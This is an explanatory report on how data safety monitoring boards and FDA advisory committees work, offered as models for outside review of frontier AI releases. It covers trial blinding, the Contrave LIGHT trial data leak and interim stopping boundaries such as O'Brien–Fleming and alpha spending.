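# Data safety monitoring boards and FDA advisory committees as models for reviewing AI releases

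## What the two kinds of medical review body are

Data safety monitoring boards and FDA advisory committees are panels of outside experts that help review new medicines in the United States. A data safety monitoring board (DSMB) examines the results of a clinical trial while the trial is running and recommends that it continue, change or stop. An advisory committee advises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which drugs may be sold. The committee usually gives its advice at a public meeting, often by a vote. Both kinds of panel have existed in some form since the 1960s.

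Data safety monitoring boards and FDA advisory committees are relevant to AI governance because the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) usually decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company judges whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises it, as do outside experts where the company thinks this appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override that group. The executive order described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) gives the US government no authority to approve or block a launch. The two medical bodies are tested ways of bringing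 outsiders into such decisions, and they work very differently.

### One drug from first trial to approval

The FDA's *Drug Approval* (2016), a teaching case with details from September 2015, follows a fictional company, Green Pharmaceuticals, and its fictional diabetes drug, lowagliflozin. Green Pharmaceuticals is the sponsor, the company or institution that runs a clinical trial (a study of a treatment in people) and takes responsibility for it. At the start, the company has tested lowagliflozin in the laboratory and in animals, and it needs two permissions before it can give the drug to anyone.

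Before starting a drug trial, a company sends the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, the protocol (the written plan of the trial) and the qualifications of the doctors who will run the trial. The agency then has 30 days to object. It can impose a clinical hold, which forbids the trial until the company fixes a stated problem, or a partial hold, which lets the trial go ahead with restrictions. If the company hears nothing by the end of the 30 days, it may begin. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial.

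The other permission comes from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics panel of scientists and non-scientists. The IRB checks that the trial's risks are reasonable and that volunteers can learn from the consent form what they are agreeing to. It continues to oversee the trial after approving it, but does not see the detailed results.

Human testing then has three phases. In Phase 1, which takes several months, researchers test the drug on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 takes up to two years and involves as many as several hundred patients. Phase 3 takes one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3. The sponsor decides after each phase whether to continue. Throughout testing, it must tell the FDA about any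 suspected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days of learning about it.

In phase 3, researchers test whether lowagliflozin works by randomly assigning each patient to the drug or to a comparison treatment, such as a placebo (a dummy pill). In a large trial, randomisation makes the two groups similar in age, weight, severity of disease and everything else that might matter, so a clear difference in their outcomes is probably due to the drug. Most such trials are also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes don't influence the results. The main measure of success is the change in haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous three months.

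Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, and in 2008 the FDA began to require evidence that new diabetes drugs do not add to that risk unacceptably. Suppose that a year into the trial, 30 of its 2,000 patients have had heart attacks. Results like these, which accumulate while a trial is still running, are called interim data. People with diabetes have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor cannot tell from any single case whether lowagliflozin is to blame, and the total of 30 is not much help either. The informative figure is the split between the two groups of 1,000. An even split would give no sign of harm, but 22 heart attacks on lowagliflozin and 8 on placebo would be alarming, because if the drug had no effect on the heart, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in only about one in sixty trials.

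The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, can point to a drug as the cause, and the sponsor's own safety staff may be able to spot it. Common events like heart attacks require a comparison between the trial's groups, which almost nobody involved in the trial is supposed to make. The company and the doctors treating the patients should not see the comparison while the trial is running, because it could change how they behave. The IRB generally sees only blinded data.

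The DSMB is generally the only oversight group with access to unblinded data on both safety and effectiveness, which shows which treatment each group of patients received. It needs both kinds of data because whether a side effect is acceptable depends on how well the drug works. The DSMB does not rule on individual cases. In the FDA's case study, a separate committee, which stays blinded, decides whether each reported heart attack really was one. The DSMB studies the resulting comparison and makes a recommendation to the sponsor, which decides whether to stop the trial.

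After the trials, the company files a new drug application containing everything it has learned, from the animal studies to Phase 3. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. The standard review of a new compound like lowagliflozin then lasts ten months. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. The review team recommends whether to approve the drug, and a senior official decides, according to the FDA's *Step 4*.

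An advisory committee takes part only if the FDA calls one. In the case study, the company's consultant thinks a meeting is unlikely because the FDA has already approved several similar drugs, but possible if an unexpected safety problem changes the balance of benefit and risk. The committee's outside experts would consider information from the company and the FDA, members of the public could comment, and the committee might recommend for or against approval. The FDA would still decide. It would send the company either an approval letter, after which lowagliflozin could go on sale, or a "complete response" letter listing the problems with the application. A company that still has the money can do more work and reapply after a complete response letter.

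Only the sponsor, the IRB and the FDA can therefore stop lowagliflozin. The sponsor can abandon it at any time, the IRB can refuse to approve a trial, and the FDA can put a trial on hold or turn down the finished drug. The DSMB and the advisory committee can only give advice when someone else must decide.

### Origins of the monitoring board

Randomised trials were still new in the 1960s, and the investigators who ran them had no outside group watching the results. At a public meeting of the FDA (2001), Susan Ellenberg, who chaired the working group that drafted the agency's guidance on DSMBs, gave an account of how this changed, though she allowed that other people might tell the story differently. The University Group Diabetes Program, a trial sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was comparing several diabetes drugs with placebo. Early on, the investigators noticed extra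 deaths from heart disease among patients on one of the drugs, the reverse of what they had hoped for. They had no statistical plan for such a case and felt too invested in the trial to trust their own judgement, so they asked outside experts to review the results.

In 1967 an outside group advising the NIH, chaired by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, recommended that trials have a formal committee to review their data as they came in. Its report to the National Heart Institute became known as the Greenberg Report. According to the appendix to the FDA's 2024 document, the group reasoned that someone had to watch the interim data to keep patients safe, but nobody could expect the people who had designed and run a trial to be fully objective about it. The concern was their objectivity more than their expertise, since they already knew the subject as well as anyone.

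Government agencies were the first to use DSMBs, mainly in large trials that measured deaths or serious illness. Ellenberg pointed out that in those trials, the evidence on whether a drug works overlaps with the evidence on whether it is safe. If deaths are expected during a study of a heart drug, for example, reviewers can tell whether the drug is preventing or causing deaths only by comparing the number in each group. Drug companies seldom used DSMBs before the 1990s. They used them more as they began to run more of these trials themselves, some jointly with government agencies that already had boards.

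### When a trial must have one

FDA rules require a DSMB only for emergency research conducted without informed consent. The rule, issued in 1996 and listed in the eCFR as *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, covers trials in patients whose lives are in danger, who cannot consent, typically because they are unconscious, and who need treatment before anyone could obtain consent from a legal representative. Because these patients cannot decide for themselves whether to take part, the rule requires other protections, including consultation with the communities where the trial will take place, public disclosure of its risks, and an independent DSMB.

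For all other trials, the FDA can only recommend a DSMB. In its 2024 draft guidance, it strongly recommends one if participants are at risk of death or serious illness, such as a heart attack or stroke. The draft was still not final in August 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a post by Advarra, a company that sells services to trial sponsors. Until the draft is final, the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) remains in force. In 1998, an inspector general's report recommended that the NIH and the FDA require DSMBs for trials that met certain conditions. Ellenberg described the FDA's guidance as a response to that report, but acknowledged that a guidance document can't really require anything. The NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs do require DSMBs for some of the trials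 they fund.

Most trials do not have a DSMB. In 2006 the FDA advised that early trials and trials of symptom relief generally do not need one, because a board costs money and complicates the work. It suggested considering a DSMB where patients already have a raised risk of death or other serious outcomes, even if the trial is measuring something milder. A Phase 3 trial of lowagliflozin could fit that description. A short trial may end before a board can affect it, so where the danger is serious enough, the agency suggests building in pauses that let the board review one group of patients before the next enrols. Since 2006 sponsors have extended the use of DSMBs to trials in rare diseases and newborn babies, and to some early trials of treatments for serious conditions.

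### Origins of the advisory committee

The FDA first turned to outside advisers because it did not have enough experts of its own. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) traces the practice to a 1962 law that required the agency to establish that a drug was effective, as well as safe, before approving it. The agency also had to assess the effectiveness of thousands of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert panels judged the effectiveness of more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970, and it used their findings to take ineffective drugs off the market. The FDA later built up its own expertise but kept consulting outsiders, and by 2023 it had 34 standing committees.

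The legal framework for these committees is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972 to restrict the use of advisory committees and make their work more visible. Such committees had multiplied across the government after the Second World War, and legislators thought that many were wasteful and that some gave industry improper influence over policy. The act requires committees that advise federal agencies to have balanced membership and, as a rule, to meet in public. Agencies must also publish transcripts and other materials from the meetings.

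FACA governs how a committee works once an agency has decided to use it. The FDA's leaders choose whether to convene a committee on a given drug, what to ask it, and whether to follow its advice, which they sometimes reject. Daval and Kesselheim note that the agency does not routinely explain any of these choices. In 1976 Congress required the FDA to consult committees extensively on medical devices, but amendments in 1990 restored much of the agency's discretion.

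### The two bodies side by side

| | DSMB | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The sponsor, the trial's steering committee, or both | The FDA |
| Who pays its members | The sponsor | The FDA |
| What it sees | Unblinded interim data from a running trial | Material from the company and FDA staff, usually on completed trials |
| Whether it meets in public | No | Yes, as a rule |
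| When it acts | At intervals during the trial | Usually during the FDA's review, if the agency calls a meeting |
| What its advice does | Recommends to the sponsor, which decides | Recommends to the FDA, which decides |

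## How a monitoring board sees data that the company may not see

While a trial is running, its DSMB knows more than the company's decision-makers about whether the drug is helping or harming patients, because the company normally cannot compare patients on the drug with those on placebo until the trial ends. An AI developer, by contrast, holds all the data on its own models.

### From the trial site to the recommendation

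When a patient in the lowagliflozin trial has a heart attack, a doctor at the trial site reports it without knowing which pill the patient was taking. Once the blinded committee confirms the heart attack, the case enters the trial's database. Staff at Green Pharmaceuticals who look at the pooled data can see the total number of heart attacks, but not how many occurred in each group.

A small group of statisticians calculates the results for each treatment group by combining the outcomes in the database with the list of who received which treatment. In 2006 the FDA advised that the results are most secure if these statisticians are independent of the sponsor and have no other part in designing or running the trial. The trial's leaders can help them design a template for their reports, but only before the first unblinded analysis.

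Using an independent statistician has a drawback, because the statistician who designed the trial knows it best and traditionally analysed the interim data as well. The FDA worried that if the trial's managers later discussed changing the main measure of success, a statistician who had seen the interim data would know which option favoured the drug and might reveal this even without speaking. The agency acknowledged that the traditional arrangement had mostly worked well, and that an outside statistician may also feel pressure from the sponsor paying them. It discouraged sponsors from giving the job to their own employees but did not rule this out, provided that secure procedures keep the results from everyone else in the company.

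The statisticians write the board a report in two parts. The open part covers how the trial is going, and the closed part compares the treatment groups. In printed copies, the groups are often labeled A and B in case a copy is lost, and board members receive the key separately. The FDA treats any results split by group as unblinded, even if the reader doesn't have the key.

The meeting has the same two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the doctors running the trial can warn the board about practical problems, such as data that are hard to collect, or tell it about results from other trials. They then leave, and the board discusses the comparison in a closed session. If a sponsor insists on having its own people in the closed session, the FDA recommends that the board be able to continue without them.

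| | Open part | Closed part |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Recruitment, dropouts, eligibility and late or missing data, for all patients together | Benefits and harms in each treatment group |
| Who receives the report | The board and the sponsor, which can pass information on to investigators and IRBs | The board only |
| Who attends the session | The board, the sponsor, investigators and sometimes FDA staff | The board and the statistician presenting the results |
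| What happens to the minutes | The sponsor receives a summary of the discussion | The board keeps them confidential until the trial ends |

After the closed session, the board gives the company its recommendation. This is usually to continue the trial, and the written report can then be a single sentence. The company learns very little from it, because the report would be the same whether the drug was slightly ahead or slightly behind. If the board recommends changing or stopping the trial, it has to explain why, and the FDA advises it to share only the data the company needs to make a decision. The company can also limit which of its staff see those data, in case the trial continues.

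### Why the company stays blinded

Knowing the interim results can change how people behave in the trial. A doctor who hears that the drug is doing badly may recruit fewer patients or watch the existing ones more closely. Patients may stop taking their pills or refuse to join. The FDA warned that even one company employee who tells no one the results could reveal them by a facial expression.

Seeing interim results can also distort a company's decisions about the trial itself. Suppose that two years into the lowagliflozin trial, another study suggests that similar drugs prevent strokes, and Green Pharmaceuticals wants to add strokes to its main measure of success. If the company has never seen how the groups compare, it can make the change without anyone suspecting that it chose an outcome on which its drug was already doing better. But if it has seen the comparison, that knowledge may bias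 the choice, and nobody can measure or correct the bias afterwards. FDA staff, who have to evaluate such changes, generally stay blinded for the same reason.

A company that knows how its drug is doing also has information that could move its share price, and it may have to decide whether to tell investors. The FDA listed protection from such "securities issues" among the advantages of an independent board.

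Pooled results can also indicate whether a treatment works. The biostatisticians Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, give the example of a cancer trial in which doctors expect about 15% of patients on the standard treatment to survive for two years. If 25% of all patients in the trial survive that long, the new drug appears to work. With two groups of equal size, that figure implies 35% survival on the drug, whereas a pooled figure of 10% would imply only 5%. These are guesses, since patients on the standard treatment may not be doing as expected, but people may act on them anyway. Some boards have discussed pooled outcomes in open session, and the figures have reached investors. Fleming and colleagues would give pooled results only to people who need them for a specific task, such as checking whether the trial is large enough.

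### Why the board should see everything

The FDA and Fleming and colleagues both think a board should know which group is receiving the new drug, because it usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Some researchers have argued that a board would be more objective if the groups were labeled only A and B. But side effects can reveal which group is receiving the drug. To prevent this, the statisticians would have to label the groups differently in the safety and effectiveness results, and the board could no longer weigh the drug's harms against its benefits.

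The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, shows the danger of giving a board coded results that don't identify the treatment groups. Its board saw only coded results until one group had 33 sudden deaths and the other had 9, with 56 and 22 deaths from all causes. When the statisticians told the board that the group with more deaths was taking the drugs, it promptly recommended stopping. Fleming and colleagues think the coding may have delayed that recommendation.

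Some sponsors have tried to show their boards only the safety data. In a trial of a drug that prevents blood clots, a board might then see extra bleeding but not the heart attacks or deaths the drug prevented, and recommend stopping a drug that did more good than harm. Seeing both benefits and harms can also help a board catch mistakes. In two trials, the board noticed that the pattern of benefits and side effects made no sense, and discovered that its report had the treatment groups reversed.

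### When the company or the FDA may look

The FDA accepts that a sponsor that expects severe side effects and has to watch for them continuously may need to see unblinded safety data during a trial. Companies also ask for interim results for business reasons, such as deciding whether to invest in a factory. The agency advises against this but does not require companies to get its permission. A company with a compelling need should discuss it with the FDA first and put its questions in writing, preferably as yes-or-no questions. Only a few employees should learn the answers, and they should have no further role in managing the trial. The company should disclose the access when it publishes the results.

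The FDA itself has limited access to the data while the trial is running. If a sponsor uses interim data to justify a change to the protocol, the agency will typically ask to see them too. In rare cases it may ask the sponsor to put it in touch with the board, for example if it is considering an application to sell a drug and has a safety concern that a second, unfinished trial might help resolve. Even then, it generally prefers to give the board information rather than evaluate the interim results itself. After the trial, the FDA can request the minutes of every meeting, including the closed sessions, and the data behind each interim analysis, so it can check what the board knew and when.

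The firewall is hardest to maintain when the FDA approves a drug on interim results and the trial has to continue afterwards, because the sponsor must see some of those results to apply for approval.

### The LIGHT trial

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. In early trials it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA withheld approval until its maker, Orexigen Therapeutics, had tested whether it harmed the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting trial, LIGHT, which randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to Contrave or placebo. The researchers planned to continue until 378 patients had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, enough to test whether Contrave raised the risk by 40%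 or more. The FDA agreed to consider approval after about a quarter of these events if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk.

Orexigen, the DSMB and the trial's steering committee (the academic experts who led the study) agreed on a data access plan. The board would release the first results to a small team at Orexigen that would prepare the application and take no part in running the trial. The company's business leaders would stay blinded, and the FDA would keep the results confidential until the trial ended.

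The first analysis, in November 2013, strongly favoured Contrave, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.59, meaning that events were occurring 41% less often on Contrave. The board released the results to the Orexigen team, and an FDA review shows that the company's application included the board's open and closed reports. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014.

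By then the plan had failed. The FDA said that more than 100 people had seen the results, including Orexigen's directors, and Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* adds that some were outside business partners. The agency concluded that LIGHT could no longer settle whether Contrave raised the risk by 40%. It required a new trial to answer that question, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT. Regulators also gave the public some clues about the interim results. Contrave's approval implied that they had ruled out a doubling of risk, and in December 2014 the European Medicines Agency's *Mysimba recommended for approval in weight management in adults*, which uses the drug's European name, described them as "reassuring".

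Orexigen had also put the interim results into a patent application in July 2014, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2018). On 3 March 2015 the company disclosed the new patent and the results in a filing to the US securities regulator. Its shares rose 32% that day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*.

On the same day, the DSMB reviewed the results from the first half of the planned events. Fleming, who chaired the board, and colleagues later separated the new events from the old ones:

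| Events counted | Contrave | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first analysis | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Between the first and second analyses | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| All events up to the second analysis | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| All events by the end of the trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

Investors were therefore buying shares on news of a 41% reduction in risk while the monitoring board could see that most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. Since the second analysis, patients on Contrave had fared worse than those on placebo. The combined results did not cross the board's thresholds for either benefit or harm, so it recommended that the trial continue and that the data stay confidential.

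PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself* suggests that the chief executive, Michael Narachi, may have felt a duty to shareholders to patent the finding once he knew of it. Narachi said in a statement that keeping data confidential conflicted with transparency rules for approved drugs. Fleming and colleagues reply that securities rules did not formally require the disclosure. Either way, Narachi would not have faced the problem if he had stayed blinded, as the plan intended.

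In May 2015 the steering committee recommended ending the trial, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* quotes the committee's chair, Steven Nissen, as saying that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice after the disclosure. The committee also published the second set of results, to correct the impression that Contrave protected the heart. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Are Problems at Orexigen Still Just Getting Started* (2015) reports that Orexigen said it could not comment on those results because most of its managers were still blinded. Its shares were down about 18% the following afternoon.

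Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that they had adequately alleged that Orexigen misled them by promoting the early results and then failing to disclose that it had newer, worse ones. The ruling, summarised in Faruqi & Faruqi's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Cert in Orexigen Suit* (2019), did not decide whether the company was liable. But it shows how a company that knows interim results can come under a legal duty to publish data it has promised to keep secret.

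The trial did not resolve the FDA's question. The final results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in risk to a 38% increase, just under the 40% limit. But Nissen and colleagues declined to call Contrave safe for the heart, because the trial had stopped at 64% of its planned events and was not designed to support an early conclusion about that limit. Only 37.5% of the Contrave group were still taking the drug after a year, which could also have hidden a real difference in risk.

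Fleming and colleagues say that companies and regulators have generally kept interim results confidential in trials of this kind, so LIGHT appears to be an exception. Orexigen later sponsored another trial of Contrave's effects on the heart, and MedPath's *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study* lists that trial as terminated too.

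## How a monitoring board decides that a trial should stop

At the first analysis of the LIGHT trial, patients on Contrave were doing much better than those on placebo. If Contrave had no effect, chance would produce a gap that wide in only about one trial in 75. By the end of the trial, the gap had almost disappeared. A DSMB looks at results like these several times during a trial and has to judge which differences are likely to last.

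### Harm, benefit and futility

A DSMB usually recommends stopping a trial because the treatment is harming patients, because it clearly works, or because the trial has little chance of showing that it works.

Harm can mean that a drug worsens the outcome it should improve, as when patients on a heart drug die more often than patients on placebo. It can also mean a side effect. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives the example of atabecestat, a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Its trial ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined, because blood tests showed signs of liver damage.

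If a treatment clearly works, patients in the comparison group and outside the trial are missing out on it. A Brazilian trial tested removing blood clots from the brains of stroke patients. The board recommended stopping when 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, because the odds of a better recovery were already more than twice as high with the procedure.

The third ground for stopping a trial is futility. A futile trial exposes patients to the risks and inconvenience of a treatment that probably doesn't help them, and uses money that could pay for other research.

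The Greenberg Report of 1967 recommended a way to close trials early if the data answered the question sooner than expected or if the trial could not achieve its aims. According to the CTSA Collaborative DSMB Workgroup's *DSMB Training Manual* (2018), the report also included trials that scientific advances elsewhere had made unnecessary.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one at least as extreme in at most 5% of trials. That 5% is the false-alarm rate for a single test. If a board tests the data several times and stops at the first significant result, the overall false-alarm rate is higher.

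In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated looks at trial data raise the chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2%. It rises to 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The figure for a trial is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

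DeMets, Pocock and Julian put the figure for five looks at nearly 19% in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (1999). That is too high, and close to the nearly 20% that McPherson calculated for ten looks in 1974, as reported in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Early results are also unstable. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which 30% of patients would recover on either treatment. About 40% of the way through, 45 patients had recovered in one group and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference. It had not been significant just before, when each group had one fewer patient. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that it meant very little.

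### Stopping boundaries

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, statisticians set a stricter threshold for each look before the trial begins. These thresholds are called stopping boundaries, and they usually apply to a number called z, which measures how large a difference is compared with the differences that chance normally produces. In a trial with two groups of equal size, z is approximately:

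z = (events on placebo − events on the drug) ÷ √(all events)

A positive z favours the drug. In a trial with a single analysis, the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes three ways to adjust that threshold for a trial with several analyses.

Pocock's 1977 method uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, the threshold is 2.41, which corresponds to a significance level of about 1.6% per look.

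Haybittle and Peto proposed a very high threshold at every look except the last. The threshold is usually 3, although DeMets and Lan give 3.5. This makes false alarms at the early looks so rare that the statisticians can use a threshold of about 1.96 at the last look.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts extremely high and falls as the data accumulate. At look k out of K, it is:

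z = c × √(K ÷ k)

For five looks c is 2.04, so the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Statisticians find c by adjusting it until a useless drug would have a 5% probability of crossing the boundary at one or more of the five looks.

These methods assume the board decides in advance how many times to look at the data, and the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming formulas also assume that equal amounts of new data arrive between looks. In practice, boards meet when their members are free. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave propranolol or placebo to 3,837 heart attack survivors, the board used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries but met on dates fixed by the calendar. Some statisticians later criticised this mismatch, and Lan and DeMets developed a more flexible method called alpha spending.

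Alpha is the total false-alarm rate the trial can tolerate, normally 5%. The statisticians choose a formula for how much of it the board may have used up, or "spent", by any point in the trial. If t is the fraction of the planned data that has arrived, two common choices are:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96 ÷ √t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x
- Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

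Halfway through the trial, the first formula has released 0.6 percentage points of the 5% and the second has released 3.1. At each meeting the statisticians work out t, subtract what the board has already spent from the allowance released so far, and convert the remainder into a threshold for z. The board can therefore meet early, late or more often than planned. A board could abuse this by scheduling extra meetings when results are close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying hard to exploit a spending formula could double the false-alarm rate, but that the effect is small with the usual formulas.

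### A worked example

Suppose Green Pharmaceuticals runs a larger trial to find out whether lowagliflozin prevents heart attacks. Half the patients take the drug and half take placebo, and the trial will continue until 400 patients have had a heart attack. With that many, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks. The board looks at the results each time another 80 patients have had a heart attack.

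| Look | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks on placebo | z | Pocock threshold | Haybittle–Peto threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (80 in total) | 30 | 50 | 2.24 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 4.56 |
| 2 (160) | 66 | 94 | 2.21 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| 3 (240) | 101 | 139 | 2.45 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 (320) | 134 | 186 | 2.91 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| 5 (400) | – | – | – | 2.41 | about 1.96 | 2.04 |

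At the first look, patients on lowagliflozin have had 40% fewer heart attacks. A board using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would stop the trial, but z is below all three adjusted thresholds, so the trial continues.

By the second look, the gap has grown from 20 heart attacks to 28, but the total has doubled. Chance tends to produce larger gaps when the total is larger, so z hardly changes.

At the third interim analysis, the z-statistic passes Pocock's threshold for stopping, but not O'Brien and Fleming's. It passes O'Brien and Fleming's at the fourth analysis, when patients on the drug have had 28% fewer heart attacks than the control group. A board using the Haybittle–Peto threshold would continue the trial to its planned end.

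The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is easier to picture as a count. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that the method compares the accumulated difference with a fixed value. In this trial that value is 41, so the drug crosses the boundary if, at any look, the board sees at least 41 more heart attacks on placebo than on lowagliflozin. A gap that large would be extraordinary among the first 80 heart attacks but much less surprising among 400.

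Pocock's method gives a board a better chance of stopping a trial early, but a trial that runs to the end has to meet a higher threshold, so it needs more patients. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) replayed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under different stopping rules. The Pocock version needed 838 patients and the O'Brien–Fleming version needed 702.

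### Futility and conditional power

Suppose the third look had instead shown 120 heart attacks in each group. The board might ask for the conditional power, which is the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come.

To reach O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold, placebo would need at least 101 of the remaining 160 heart attacks, and lowagliflozin no more than 59. If the drug really does prevent a quarter of heart attacks, as the company hoped, the most likely split is about 91 to 69. The chance of getting 101 or more is then about 8%. If the drug does nothing, it is less than one in a thousand. The general formula is:

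Conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) ÷ √(1 − t)]

Here z is the current result, t is the fraction of the data already collected, c is the final threshold, and θ is the value of z the researchers would expect at the end of the trial if their assumption is correct. In the example, z is 0, t is 0.6 and c is 2.04. Assuming the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, θ is 2.88.

Conditional power depends on whether researchers assume that the drug works as well as they originally hoped, as well as it has so far, or not at all. According to Ciolino and colleagues, researchers typically treat a trial as futile if conditional power falls below a threshold of between 10% and 20%. The lowagliflozin trial's conditional power would fall below that threshold even if the drug worked as well as the company originally hoped.

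SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control in stroke patients, stopped for futility after its fourth interim analysis, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. The researchers had set the futility boundary with a spending formula instead of conditional power. A good outcome occurred in 20.5% of patients on intensive treatment and 21.6% on standard treatment.

Stopping for futility cannot produce a false claim that a drug works, but it can make researchers miss a real effect. A drug may help some patients and harm others even when the two groups have similar results overall. The choice of boundary can also determine whether a trial stops. In the myeloma replay, the trial would have continued under the O'Brien–Fleming design, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 at the second look, but would have stopped for futility under the Pocock design, with a hazard ratio of 0.88.

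### Why boards do not simply follow the boundary

In *Enhancing Trial Integrity by Protecting the Independence of Data Monitoring Committees*, Fleming, Hennekens and colleagues (2014) list the idea that boards use "stopping rules" among a dozen common myths. They prefer the term "monitoring guidelines". A stopping boundary usually covers only the trial's main outcome, but a board has to consider much more.

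In the propranolol trial, z reached 2.82 at the sixth of seven planned looks, well past the threshold of 2.23. The board still debated at length whether to stop. Propranolol clearly saved lives over three years, but doctors also wanted to know whether patients should take it for five years or more, and stopping would leave that question open. The board decided that the results had to become public, and the trial ended almost a year early.

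Other outcomes can be a reason to continue a trial. DeMets and Lan describe a hypothetical trial in which a treatment crosses the stopping boundary for delaying AIDS while deaths among treated patients are rising. A board might reasonably continue that trial to find out whether the treatment does more good than harm.

Outside evidence can be a reason to stop a trial before its results reach a stopping boundary. The CARET trial tested whether beta-carotene and vitamin A prevented lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers. Lung cancer was 28% more common in the treated group. This difference did not meet the trial's own criteria for stopping, but a Finnish trial had just found a similar trend in 28,000 smokers. The CARET board recommended ending treatment, and treatment ended 21 months early.

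A board must also check whether its data are complete, because hospitals can take weeks or months to report a death. Fleming and colleagues recommend that reports to the board cover all events up to a date six to nine weeks before the meeting.

### Less proof for harm than for benefit

The FDA says in its 2024 draft guidance that a board should usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a board stops a trial for benefit too early, doctors may adopt a drug that doesn't work. To stop a trial for harm, the board only needs to conclude that the risk to patients in the trial is no longer worth taking.

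Some trials set their boundaries so that stopping for harm takes less evidence than stopping for benefit. MERIT-HF tested metoprolol in patients with heart failure, for whom doctors had previously thought such drugs might be dangerous. The z-statistic had to exceed 3.5 to cross the boundary for benefit, but it only had to fall below a threshold that moved from −2.6 to −2.3 during the trial to cross the boundary for harm. Metoprolol crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

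Boards have stopped trials on weak evidence of harm. In CONSENSUS II, 11.0% of heart attack patients given early injections of enalapril died within six months, compared with 10.2% on placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. But the results had ruled out a worthwhile benefit, and hardly any doctors were using the injections, so the board thought a more precise answer wouldn't benefit patients.

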